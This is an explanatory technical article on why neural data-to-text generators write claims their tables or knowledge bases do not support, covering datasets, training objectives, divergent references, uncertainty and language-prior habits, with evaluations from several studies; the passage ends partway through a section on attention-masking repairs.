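# Faithfulness of neural text generators to tables and knowledge bases: why fluent models add unsupported claims, and what adversarial training and verifier rewards do about it

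## What does it mean for a text to be faithful to a table?

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of sentences from structured data, such as a table, database records, or a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. Typical uses include weather forecasts, sports reports and product descriptions. Engineers long built these systems from rules, with one module to choose what to say and another to decide how to say it. Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) observed in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* that neural systems, which learn the task from examples, blur this division. A single model chooses the content and words it in the same pass. The output usually reads well but can contain claims that the data do not support. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, call such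 errors unacceptable in journalism, financial reporting and medical information.

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the table first has to become a string. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, did this with a template that scans the cells row by row and turns them into a paragraph. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, write the same facts out as CSV, JSON or Markdown. The model then produces its text one token at a time. If T is the table and Y = y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is the text, the probability of the text is

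p(Y|T) = p(y₁|T) × p(y₂|y₁, T) × … × p(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, T)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the table and everything written so far. Training usually raises the probability of the reference texts, the human-written texts that accompany the tables in the training data. No term in the formula compares a claim with a cell, so the model assigns a probability to a wrong number just as it does to any other token.

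### Four sentences about a medal table

Chen and colleagues illustrate the task with a small table from a tournament:

| Nation | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mexico | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Colombia | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A model might write any of these:

- "Canada won 3 gold medals." The number sits in a cell, and the sentence copies it.
- "Canada won one more gold medal than Mexico." No cell contains this, but 3 − 2 = 1.
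- "Mexico won 3 gold medals." Mexico won 2; the 3 is its silver count.
- "Canada won its third gold on the final day." Perhaps it did. The table has no dates.

A text is faithful to its source when every claim in it follows from the source, whether copied or inferred. Researchers distinguish surface statements, which repeat a cell, from logical statements, which require counting, comparing or aggregating. In *ToTTo*, Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020) told their annotators to treat a phrase as supported if the table's cells or titles state it directly, or if a reader can logically infer it from them. One unsupported piece of information makes the whole sentence unfaithful. Trigg and Hougen (2025), in *Logical Table-to-Text Generation*, are a little stricter and require each claim to follow necessarily from the table alone.

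The other two sentences contain unsupported claims, which much of the literature calls hallucinations. The one about Mexico is a contradiction, because the table rules it out. The one about the final day is an addition, because the table neither confirms it nor rules it out. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a basketball example of each. The data list 18 wins and 5 losses for the Houston Rockets, but the text contradicts them by giving the record as 18 and 4. The text also adds that Houston has won six of its last seven games, and the data contain nothing about that.

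Many papers call this pair "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", following Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, though the terms don't match exactly. Maynez and colleagues sorted errors by where the material came from. They classed a summary's description of Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor" as intrinsic because it recombined words from the article, although the article never denied the claim. Ji and colleagues sort errors by their logical relation to the source, so the same error counts as an addition. The logical version suits tables better, since a person can usually decide it by looking at the cells.

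Whether a text is faithful depends on the source it is compared with. Chen and colleagues' original medal table has a fifth column that lists a sport for each nation, and Canada's is ice hockey. A sentence about Canadian ice hockey therefore adds information to the four columns above, even though it copies a fact from the original table.

### The datasets

Six collections of sources and reference texts recur in this research.

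WikiBio, the largest of these datasets, was introduced by Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016) in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*. It covers 728,321 biographies from English Wikipedia and pairs each article's infobox (the table of facts beside the text) with the article's first sentence. RotoWire, from Wiseman and colleagues, covers about 4,900 basketball games and pairs each game's statistics, some 628 records, with a professionally written summary of around 337 words for fantasy-basketball fans. In both datasets, the writers knew more than the paired table contains, so many of the texts are divergent references, which report things their source lacks. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) proposes trimming from RotoWire whatever the game statistics do not support.

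In WebNLG, people wrote the texts to fit the data. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) describes 25,298 pairs of a short text and a small set of triples from DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia. A typical set gives the birth date, birthplace and occupation of the astronaut John E Blaha, and the text puts all three into one sentence.

ToTTo is a dataset with 120,761 training examples in which the task is to write one sentence about a few highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. Parikh and colleagues started from real Wikipedia sentences and had annotators delete whatever the table did not support. In a sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker, for instance, the annotators cut the clause about her German under-23 title.

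Chen and colleagues built LogicNLG, a dataset of about 37,000 logical statements about 7,392 Wikipedia tables. Each sentence requires some inference from its table. *Logic2Text* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020), by an overlapping team, writes out the inference by pairing 10,753 sentences with logical forms, small programs that run on the table and return true or false. For the medal table, "one more gold than Mexico" would become something like `eq(diff(gold of Canada, gold of Mexico), 1)`. The sentences fall into seven types, including counts, superlatives, comparisons and majorities.

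### Truth, fluency and coverage

A text can be faithful to its source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models sets of triples in which they had deliberately changed some facts. One set dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, which is the correct year but contradicts the source. If it had copied 2013, the sentence would have been faithful but false.

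Not everyone would mark down a correct year because it is missing from the table. Thomson and Reiter ask annotators to mark only what is false in the world, whatever the data contain. In their example, a system with no schedule data writes a sentence about a team's next game. They call this "pure hallucination", but they don't count it as an error if the game took place as described, and they think this is closer to what users want. Maynez and colleagues likewise accept additions to a summary when background knowledge supports them, though they found that over 90% of the additions in the summaries they studied were erroneous. Those summaries came from 2020 systems, and today's models have far more factual knowledge. Yet when Kochelka and colleagues had models sort local Czech and Slovak facts into real, altered and invented, the best model was right only 54% of the time, against 33% for guessing.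 A model's memory is a poor basis for adding facts of that sort, and it provides no basis for additions about private or brand-new data.

Someone reading a match report ultimately cares whether it is true. To test whether the model used its table, though, we have to check faithfulness, because a model that ignores the table and remembers the answer would still score perfectly on truth.

Fluency is a separate matter again: whether a text is grammatical and natural. In the ToTTo study, human judges found 88% of the outputs of one 2020 model completely fluent and 76% faithful. The gap can also run the other way. Kochelka and colleagues had models write in Upper Sorbian, a language with some 25,000 speakers, and the large ones averaged 4.85 out of 5 for faithfulness and only 3.53 for fluency. (The grader was another language model, about half a point harsher on fluency than human annotators,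 which does not close the gap.)

BLEU and perplexity, two common automatic scores, are poor measures of faithfulness. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text, so more predictable wording gets a lower value. Chen and colleagues use both only to measure fluency, which is reasonable because "Mexico won 3 gold medals" and "Mexico won 2 gold medals" differ by one token, and a wrong number may barely change either score.

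Coverage is the share of the source's relevant content that a text reports. "Canada won 3 gold medals" is faithful but leaves out eight of the table's nine numbers. Because a model can improve its faithfulness by writing less, Song and colleagues checked coverage as well as errors when they compared training methods. Not all papers separate faithfulness from coverage. For example, Kochelka and colleagues use a faithfulness score that also penalizes omissions.

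### Hard cases

Background knowledge causes the most difficulty. In the sample game that Wiseman and colleagues print, Dwight Howard has 23 points and 17 rebounds. The table doesn't contain the term "double-double", but anyone who knows that it means ten or more in two categories can derive it from the cells. If the data list a Memphis Grizzlies game as a home game but give no city, the claim that it took place in Memphis is nearly always true but does not follow from the data, because, as Thomson and Reiter point out, teams occasionally play "home" games elsewhere. A reasonable rule is to allow knowledge of what words mean but not further facts about the people and places in the table. Even careful datasets contain sentences that break this rule. Of 100 ToTTo sentences that Parikh and colleagues sampled, 12 needed background information.

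Some claims also depend on assuming that the table is complete. "Canada won the most gold medals in the tournament" follows only if the table lists every nation that won one. Most readers would take a medal table to be complete, and Chen and colleagues treat nearly the same sentence as a correct inference. It would not be a correct inference from a table of selected results.

A rounded figure can reasonably be called faithful if the exact figure lies within the range that the wording conveys, though borderline cases are open to argument. Canada took 6 of the 16 medals, or 37.5%, so "about 38 percent" is fine and "nearly 40 percent" probably is too, but a bare "40 percent" is harder to defend.

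Vague words leave more room for disagreement about whether a table supports a claim. Canada won half the golds at the tournament, but it also tied with Mexico on total medals and won the fewest silvers, so readers could disagree about whether it "dominated". The human writer of a RotoWire summary wrote that Atlanta "dominated in the paint" (the area near the basket), then gave the score there, 58 to 26, so that readers could judge for themselves. Without such numbers, annotators can disagree. Thomson and Reiter's annotators disagreed over whether a team's "frontcourt did most of the damage" because some counted two players as the frontcourt and others counted three. The researchers tried using a glossary but later dropped it.

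The same RotoWire summary also makes a causal claim when it credits Atlanta's win to the team's defense, citing the opponent's 42% shooting. The writer is judging that this statistic helps explain the win. Trigg and Hougen include causal connections among the inferences a model should draw from a table. Under their definition of fidelity, however, a causal claim is faithful only if it necessarily follows from the table, and such claims almost never follow from a table of counts. The exception is a claim that only explains a calculation, such as "Canada leads the gold column because 3 is more than 2."

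A text can also mislead through what it implies. "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", placed after a sentence about the Grizzlies' leading scorer, suggests that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, when he actually played for their opponents. Thomson and Reiter class this as a context error. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) has a "misleading" category for claims that are technically true but distort the picture. "Mexico won three times as many silver medals as Canada" would fall into this category if it were the only sentence in a report on which country did best.

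The definition is still workable. In 21 basketball stories written by neural systems from 2017 to 2020, Thomson and Reiter's annotators found 418 errors by the real-world standard. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers and 105 were wrong names, while 19 were context errors and 6 were claims that nobody could check. The best current models make fewer plain misreadings, at least on short inputs, so borderline claims probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

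### Why study the problem on tables?

Unsupported claims also turn up in summaries, translations and chatbot answers, but they are easier to check against a table because the evidence is explicit. Checking a sentence about the medal table only requires looking at nine numbers, while checking a summary of a news article requires reading and interpreting the article. Many claims about tables also reduce to arithmetic. Trigg and Hougen value the task because the input is explicit and one can list every valid operation on it.

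Structured data also allow clean experiments, because a researcher can change one cell and keep the rest fixed. If Canada's 3 golds become 5, a faithful comparison with Mexico has to change from "one more" to "three more". A model that still writes "one more" is not using the cell. Kochelka and colleagues built their altered triples on this principle, replacing names, places and dates with others of the same type.

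The arithmetic is easier, though, than working out which calculation a sentence stands for. Logic2Text ran every logical form on its table and kept only those that returned true, but still needed people to check that each program meant the same as its sentence. A program can return true without testing what the sentence claims. For example, "Canada won 3 gold medals" would pass a program that counts the nations in the table, because there are three. Verifiers, the models and programs that judge whether a source supports a text, must also match each sentence to the right calculation.

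## Why does learning from reference texts teach a model to add unsupported claims?

The usual method of raising the probability of the reference texts is maximum-likelihood training. It minimizes a loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each of the n tokens in a reference text:

L = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁|T) + log p(y₂|y₁, T) + … + log p(yₙ|y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, T)]

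Each token contributes one equally weighted term to the training objective, so the number in "3 gold medals" counts as much as the word "the". Chen and colleagues therefore call the objective fluency-driven.

### What a wrong number costs

The sentence "Canada finished the tournament with a total of 3 gold medals" has 11 tokens, close to the LogicNLG average of 11 words. Suppose a model predicts the other ten tokens as well as any model could but cannot find the right cell, so it treats the four numbers in the medal table, 0 to 3, as equally likely. It gives the correct number a probability of 1/4, which adds log 4 = 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the total loss. A model that reads the cell would add nothing. Averaged over 11 tokens, the increase is 0.126. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, therefore rises by a factor of e^0.126, or about 13%, even though the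 sentence is false three times out of four.

Differences in wording can outweigh a change of that size. When Chen and colleagues moved from the small to the medium version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, perplexity on LogicNLG fell from 8.8 to 6.8, or 23%. Learning to read the number in the example would lower perplexity by 12%.

The loss still pushes a model toward the right number, because reading the cell would lower the loss by those 1.39 nats. Choosing among four equally common verbs adds the same loss, but reading the table can't reduce it. If every reference text were faithful, and the model had enough data and capacity to work out each number, maximum-likelihood training would produce a faithful model. Unsupported claims must therefore have another cause, and the best-documented one is unfaithful reference texts.

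### Reference texts that go beyond the table

The WikiBio table for the musician Michael Dahlquist gives his dates, birthplace and occupation but mentions no band. The reference text calls him a drummer "in the Seattle band Silkworm". In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) had three crowd workers judge each pair of table and reference. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained information that the table did not support. This figure is approximate because the workers often disagreed about what a reader can reasonably infer. In a separate comparison, workers instructed to count any addition against a text preferred the best model's outputs to the human-written references.

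Maximum-likelihood training reproduces such additions at the rate at which they occur. Suppose that 60% of the references for tables like Dahlquist's go on to name a band and 40% stop at "drummer". If the model gives the band a probability of p, its expected loss at that point is

−0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67 nats. A model that named a band only 5% of the time would have a loss of 1.82 nats, so training would push it back toward 60%. When the trained model samples from its probabilities, it names a band 60% of the time. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it names one every time. The table doesn't indicate which band, so the model fills in one that is common in such sentences.

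Three models trained on WikiPerson, a dataset that pairs tables about people with descriptions averaging 4.3 sentences, added unsupported names, places and dates about as often as the reference texts did. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, counted those in each text that matched nothing in the table. The references contained 0.096 per word, and the models produced 0.091, 0.093 and 0.099, although they differed a good deal in quality. The count misses unsupported claims that involve no named entity, but human annotators agreed with 94% of its decisions.

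Models do not always add unsupported words as often as their reference texts do. For the WikiBio dataset, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021), in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, automatically flagged 23.8% of words in the references as unsupported, but only 4.2% in the output of a standard model. A likely reason is that additions vary. If one reference adds a band, another a nationality and a third a spouse, the first word of each addition may be less probable than a full stop, so a decoder that favors probable tokens ends the sentence. The flagging procedure may also miss some of the model's unsupported words, because it treats a word as supported if it often accompanies a cell's value elsewhere in the dataset, and a model is most likely to learn such typical additions. Closer imitation of the references still brought more unsupported words, with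 a rate of 10.1% for the model with the highest BLEU score in the comparison.

### What cleaning the references changes

One remedy is to remove the unsupported material before training. In WikiPerson, it clusters toward the end of the reference texts, so Liu and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each. Training BART, a pretrained model, on these sentences cut unsupported entities in its output from 0.099 to 0.043 per word. It also cut the share of table records that appeared in the output from 98% to 75%, because the deleted sentences contained supported facts too.

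Choosing whole examples worked better there. Liu and colleagues trained BART on the 5% of examples with the fewest unsupported entities, and it produced 0.018 unsupported entities per word, against 0.094 after training on a random 5%. Coverage was about 99% in both cases. BLEU fell from 26.8 to 11.8. Some drop is expected because the test references still contain the additions. But Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, got a poor result from the cleanest 20% of WikiBio. Precision hardly moved (75.9 to 76.3 on PARENT, a score from Dhingra and colleagues that compares a text with both its table and its reference), while recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. Pretraining probably explains the difference. BART had already learned to write from large amounts of other text, whereas Filippova's network had to learn English from the remaining biographies.

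Filippova instead kept all the data and labeled it. The method sorts the training examples into five groups by how much unsupported material they seem to contain and puts the group's tag in front of each table. The model learns what kind of text goes with each tag, and at generation time the user supplies the tag for the cleanest group. One measure of unsupported material counts the words that a reference shares with its table. Another compares a model trained with the tables to one trained on the reference texts alone. If a table lists a writer's profession but not his nationality, the model with the table gives "writer" a high probability after "is a". When the reference continues with "french", the model without the table gives that word a higher probability than the other model does, so the method counts it as unsupported.

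Tagging a whole sentence is crude when only one detail, such as a birthday, lacks support. Rebuffel and colleagues labeled individual words and gave the model three parallel decoders. During training, one decoder was active on supported words, one on unsupported words, and one on all words to keep the text fluent. The user sets the decoders' weights when generating text, and the best setting gave the decoder for unsupported words a weight of only 0.1. For comparison, they also trained a standard model on the references with the words labeled unsupported deleted.

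Human raters judged several of these systems on WikiBio:

| Text | Fully faithful | Table cells reported | Ratings from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts | 32% | 4.47 | Rebuffel and colleagues |
| Standard model | 51% | 4.5 | Fillippova |
| Sentence tags from word overlap | 76% | 4.3 | Fillippova |
| Sentence tags from two models | 66% | 4.5 | Fillippova |
| Flagged words deleted | 86% | 4.07 | Rebuffel and colleagues |
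| Word labels, three decoders | 77% | 4.46 | Rebuffel and colleagues |

The two groups of raters may have applied different standards, so small gaps between the studies mean little, but the pattern within each study is clear enough. Deleting the flagged words gave the most faithful texts but also overly short ones, such as "wayne r. dynes is a professor" for a man whose table also lists him as a historian and encyclopedist. Labeling the words instead kept most or all of the coverage. On a deliberately noisy version of ToTTo, with the original Wikipedia sentences restored, deletion did even worse, and raters found only 9% of the resulting texts fully fluent. The model with word labels was fully faithful 56% of the time, compared with 21% for a standard model.

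Even references that people wrote to fit a table contain some errors. In *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, Onderková and Dušek used a language model to translate LogicNLG's references into queries in Prolog, a logic programming language, and ran them on the tables. About 80% passed. Of 20 failures they checked by hand, ten came from badly formed queries, six from a wrong name or number in the reference, and four from an unstated assumption, such as that the last row is a total. One reference gives a town's population as 72 where the table has 71. If those 20 cases are typical, roughly one reference in ten has a problem. That is far fewer than in WikiBio, and too few to account for all the errors of models trained on such data. For example, the 2020 model that judges found faithful only 76% of the time was trained on ToTTo's cleaned references.

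### Writing from left to right

Part of the remainder may come from exposure bias, a mismatch between training and writing. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens of the reference text, but when it writes, it continues from its own earlier tokens. Suppose the model has written "Colombia has 5". No count, total or difference in the medal table gives 5 for Colombia, so no statement about medals can truthfully complete the sentence. Faithful references never begin this way, so the model has seen no examples of how to recover. It will probably continue with "more silver medals", as it would after a correct number, and a standard decoder cannot go back to change the 5.

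It is unclear how much exposure bias contributes to unsupported claims. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions it only as one of nine causes that other researchers have proposed. More errors toward the end of a text would not prove that exposure bias is the cause, since in WikiPerson the references themselves get worse toward the end.

Numbers create a more specific difficulty, which Chen and colleagues describe as a mismatch between the order of the words and the order of the logic. In "Colombia has 2 more silver medals than Canada", the 2 is the difference between Colombia's 3 silvers and Canada's 1. Calculating it requires the column, the other country and the direction of the comparison, but the words for all three come after the number. The number then limits how the sentence can truthfully continue. Once the text reads "Colombia has 2 more",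 the only true comparison with another nation is silver medals against Canada, so if the next word is "gold", the sentence will be false however it ends.

A model that writes left to right could in principle get such sentences right every time, because a product of next-token probabilities can express any distribution over whole sentences. But it would have to work out the entire comparison internally while computing a single token, the "2", and the loss does not reward the intermediate steps. In 2020, even the best of Chen and colleagues' models wrote logically correct sentences only a little over 20% of the time, and it could not handle sums and averages. They got some improvement by having the model write a template with blanks first, which gives it more of the sentence to work from when it chooses the names and numbers.

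### A model that does not write from left to right

Diffusion language models avoid the fixed left-to-right order by starting from a row of masked positions and filling them in over many steps, using the words on both sides as context. Such a model could in principle choose "silver" and "Canada" before the number. In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) tested LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 ToTTo examples. Most ToTTo sentences restate cells, so this tests plain reporting more than calculation.

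The prompts contained zero to ten demonstrations, each a similar table with its reference text. Merimi and colleagues scored the outputs with BLEU and with an entailment model, which estimates the probability that the table implies the text. They also fine-tuned a copy of LLaDA with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

| Demonstrations | BLEU, original | Entailment, original | BLEU, fine-tuned | Entailment, fine-tuned |
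|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 | 12.1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 | 24.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 | 23.3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 | 23.9 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 | 22.0 | 0.55 |

With five demonstrations, the original model's BLEU score rose from 11.3 to 22.0, while its entailment score fell from 0.78 to 0.52. Fine-tuning on 5,000 reference texts gave the highest BLEU score in the study but did not improve grounding. With one demonstration, the fine-tuned model's entailment score was far below the original's, and the difference was statistically significant. Its advantage in BLEU was not significant in a sentence-by-sentence comparison.

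The most likely explanation is again divergent references, which the experiment's design created here. Merimi and colleagues gave the models only the highlighted cells, without the page title. One input reads "Year: 2016", "Title: Kids in Love" and "Role: Evelyn", while the reference begins with the name of the actress, Alma Jodorowsky, which appears in none of those cells. From examples like this, a model learns to begin a sentence about a film role with a performer's name. LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams starred as Evelyn, and the fine-tuned version named Colin Hanks. Both sentences resemble the reference more closely than a faithful sentence that omits the performer.

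The pattern also appears outside diffusion models. In the same study, the first demonstration raised BLEU and lowered entailment for GPT-2, the slightly later GPT-Neo and a smaller diffusion model called MDLM. GPT-2's entailment score fell from 0.52 to 0.24.

The models made different kinds of errors. Merimi and colleagues read 30 outputs from each of four models, all prompted with three demonstrations. GPT-2 drifted off topic or repeated parts of the prompt in 40% of outputs and GPT-Neo in 30%, and neither produced a single faithful text. LLaDA drifted in 10% and was faithful in 47%, and its typical mistake was to use a wrong name. Fine-tuning LLaDA raised wrong-name errors from 23% to 40% and cut faithful outputs to 27%.

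These comparisons are weak evidence about diffusion itself. GPT-2 had 117 million parameters and GPT-Neo 1.3 billion, so LLaDA's better focus may reflect its larger size, and larger left-to-right models might well make the same subtle mistakes. With 30 texts per model, the drop from 47% to 27% amounts to six texts. The shares are also hard to compare because the categories don't add up to 100% for any model. The entailment score is a rough guide too, because GPT-2 averaged 0.30 in the setting where human checkers found none of its texts faithful. The fall from 0.78 to 0.52 within one model is more informative than any single value.

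### Does a model have to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model will produce some false statements even if its training data contain none. Their proof starts by dividing the plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. It then turns the language model into a classifier that calls a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test for this classifier is an even mixture of valid responses and randomly chosen errors. If it often fails to tell them apart, the model must also generate errors:

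error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces responses above the threshold and how often the training data contain them. Maximum-likelihood training tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities for those responses would reduce the loss.

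The inequality matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out an obscure person's birthday from other birthdays, and there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their result extends an earlier bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

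The case of Canada's gold medals is different because the answer is in the prompt. The theorem covers prompts, and an error can be defined as any claim that the prompt does not support. But a classifier given the table could in principle separate "3 gold medals" from "2 gold medals" perfectly. Its classification error would then be zero, making the right-hand side of the inequality zero or less, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to misreport the cell. The result about birthdays does not apply either, because it assumes that the correct answers are random and independent from one prompt to the next.

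The argument does apply to such cases when the model cannot do the reading or the arithmetic. For questions with one correct answer among C choices, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is at least 2 × (1 − 1/C) times the lowest classification error that any model of the same type can achieve. With the four candidate numbers from the medal table and a type of model that cannot tell right from wrong better than chance (a classification error of 1/2), the bound is 75%, which equals the failure rate of the guess in the 11-token sentence.

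A model can get a question wrong even when the prompt contains the answer. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Writing the steps first also means the model doesn't have to state the answer before the reasoning it depends on. So errors about the contents of a table reflect the limits of a particular model and how it works, and no statistical barrier prevents better models from reducing them.

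Additions are more like the birthdays. Dahlquist's table does not determine his band, so a model that has learned from divergent references to name one has to recall it or guess. The model learns from the references to add such details, and the statistical argument explains why they are so often wrong. However, the proof assumes error-free training data, and WikiBio's additions are errors by the standard of faithfulness even when they are true. Kalai and colleagues treat errors in the data separately, as "garbage in, garbage out", and expect them to raise the error rate further.

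In data-to-text generation, a model can always leave out a detail instead of guessing, which serves as its "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so guessing never lowers the expected score. BLEU can also reward guessing. Dhingra and colleagues made up a sentence that places Dahlquist in the Grateful Dead, and it scores 0.79 because it shares the words "band" and "in the" with the reference, while the faithful sentence that stops at "drummer" scores 0.71. But ROUGE, another word-matching measure, scores the faithful sentence slightly higher.

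### Uncertain guesses and confident errors

If unsupported claims come from guessing, they should be more common where the model is uncertain. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. A guess among four equally likely numbers has an entropy of 1.39 nats, which is also its average loss. They trained a small recurrent network on ToTTo, ranked its sentences by average entropy per token, and had people rate sentences from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The most certain sentences were faithful 99% of the time, the middle group 79% and the least certain 41%. Only 46% of the least certain group were fluent, so some of these tables may have been hard to describe.

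Xiao and Wang then tried to discourage the network from using uncertain wording. They trained five copies and penalized continuations on which the copies disagreed. In samples of 100 texts, a moderate penalty raised the faithful share from 79% to 84%, a gain small enough to be chance, while BLEU fell from 40.1 to 33.6 and fluency from 92% to 83%. A stronger penalty brought faithfulness back down to 80%. Much of the effect came from leaving content out. For example, the network without the penalty wrote that Janet Gaynor won the Academy Award for best actress "for his performance in janet gaynor", and the penalty made it end the sentence after the award.

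Such a penalty also cannot catch a model that is confidently wrong, a possibility that Xiao and Wang acknowledge. If 95% of the references for similar tables call the subject American, a well-trained model will write "American" for a table that lists no nationality. If the other 5% are spread over about twenty alternatives, the entropy of that prediction is at most about 0.35 nats, less than half the average for a typical sentence in their study.

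## How do habits of language override what the table says?

A model that writes "American" for a table with no nationality column is following a habit that nothing in the table opposes. The same habit can win even when the table does oppose it. Bayes' rule splits the log-probability of a text into two parts:

log p(Y|T) = log p(Y) + log [p(T|Y) / p(T)]

The first term is the language prior, the text's log-probability before the model takes the table into account. The second is the evidence from the table, which is positive if the table makes the text more likely, negative if it makes the text less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. A network doesn't calculate the two terms separately, but any probability it assigns can be split this way.

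One table in LogicNLG lists the release dates of the album *Black Ice*. The United Kingdom appears twice and the United States once, yet a model built on GPT-2 wrote that the album came out twice in the United States. Habits of language can cause such an error when the model reads the table poorly. Suppose that before reading the table, the model assigns the American version of the sentence nine times the probability of the British one, and that the evidence it gets from the table favors the British version by only four to one. The false sentence is still ahead by 9 to 4, so if these are the only two candidates, the model gives it a probability of 69%.

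If a model were trained on faithful texts and read the country column perfectly, it would give the American version an evidence term of minus infinity, which no prior could outweigh. A strong prior therefore leads to unsupported claims where the table lacks the relevant information or the model misreads the table.

### "Highest" goes with "attendance"

Liu, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Robustness of Natural Language Generation from Logical Forms*, looked for such habits in models trained on Logic2Text. In their setup the model receives a logical form together with the table's caption. The program already contains the result of the calculation, so the model only has to put it into words. One of the tables covers a New Jersey Devils hockey season:

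| Date | Score | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2 | 2–3 | 14,523 |
| November 17 | 6–2 | 19,621 |
| November 30 | 0–4 | 15,081 |

The original program is `eq(hop(argmax(all_rows, attendance), date), november 17)`. `argmax` picks the row with the largest attendance, `hop` reads the date in that row, and `eq` checks whether that date is November 17. GPT-2 correctly wrote that the game with the highest attendance was on November 17.

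Liu and colleagues then swapped the two columns, giving `eq(hop(argmax(all_rows, date), attendance), 15081)`. This program means that the latest game drew 15,081 people. GPT-2 wrote, "the game with the highest attendance was the game played in 2005." Both programs contain `argmax` and `attendance`, and a model can tell only from the nesting that `argmax` no longer applies to `attendance`. It does so often in the training data that a model can write "highest attendance" whenever it sees both terms.

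The team altered 809 programs by hand in this way, leaving the tables unchanged, and wrote a new reference sentence for each program. Their automatic consistency score checks whether the program's operators, numbers and column headers appear in the sentence. They also read 100 sentences from each test set and counted how many matched their programs. For T5, another pretrained model, they started from a version trained on program code.

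| Model | Automatic, original | Automatic, altered | Human, original | Human, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.2 | 28.2 | 71 | 31 |
| T5 | 71.6 | 41.8 | 83 | 41 |
| GPT-2 with both repairs | 71.7 | 48.8 | 79 | 43 |
| T5 with both repairs | 83.4 | 59.6 | 84 | 71 |

An earlier version of the automatic score ignored column headers and so missed much of the problem. SNOWBALL, an older system, fell only from 85.4 to 82.9 on that score when given the altered programs, while the human count fell from 77 to 52.

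Models might do worse on any unusual program, so the drop alone does not prove that they were following this particular habit, but one case supports that explanation. In a program about the Scottish League Cup, the game with the highest score had 5,032 spectators. After GPT-2 wrote "highest", its final layer gave more weight to "attendance" in the program than to "score", and GPT-2 ended up describing 5,032 as the highest attendance.

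### Where the habit comes from, and two repairs

Liu and colleagues explain the habit with a causal diagram of three variables: the logical form L, the sentence Y, and the annotators' preferences U. The arrow from L to Y represents what the model should learn, which is to express the logical form it receives. But U also has arrows to both L and Y. People describing a sports table would rather mention the biggest crowd than the most recent game, and this preference shapes both the logical forms and the sentences in the dataset. U is therefore a confounder, a common cause that makes L and Y correlate beyond any effect of L on Y. The route from L back through U to Y is called a "backdoor path", and a model can use it to predict the sentence without working through the logical form.

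The diagram shows why the dataset is lopsided. Put more simply, the model fails because two rules fit most of the training examples equally well: "follow the nesting" and "put 'highest' before 'attendance'". Maximum-likelihood training does little to favor the first rule unless the data includes examples on which the two disagree.

The first repair restricts attention, which lets each token in a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2 and T5) draw information from the others. Liu and colleagues turned the program into a tree and masked attention between tokens that are not directly linked in it. In the altered hockey program, `argmax` can then draw on `date` but not on `attendance`.

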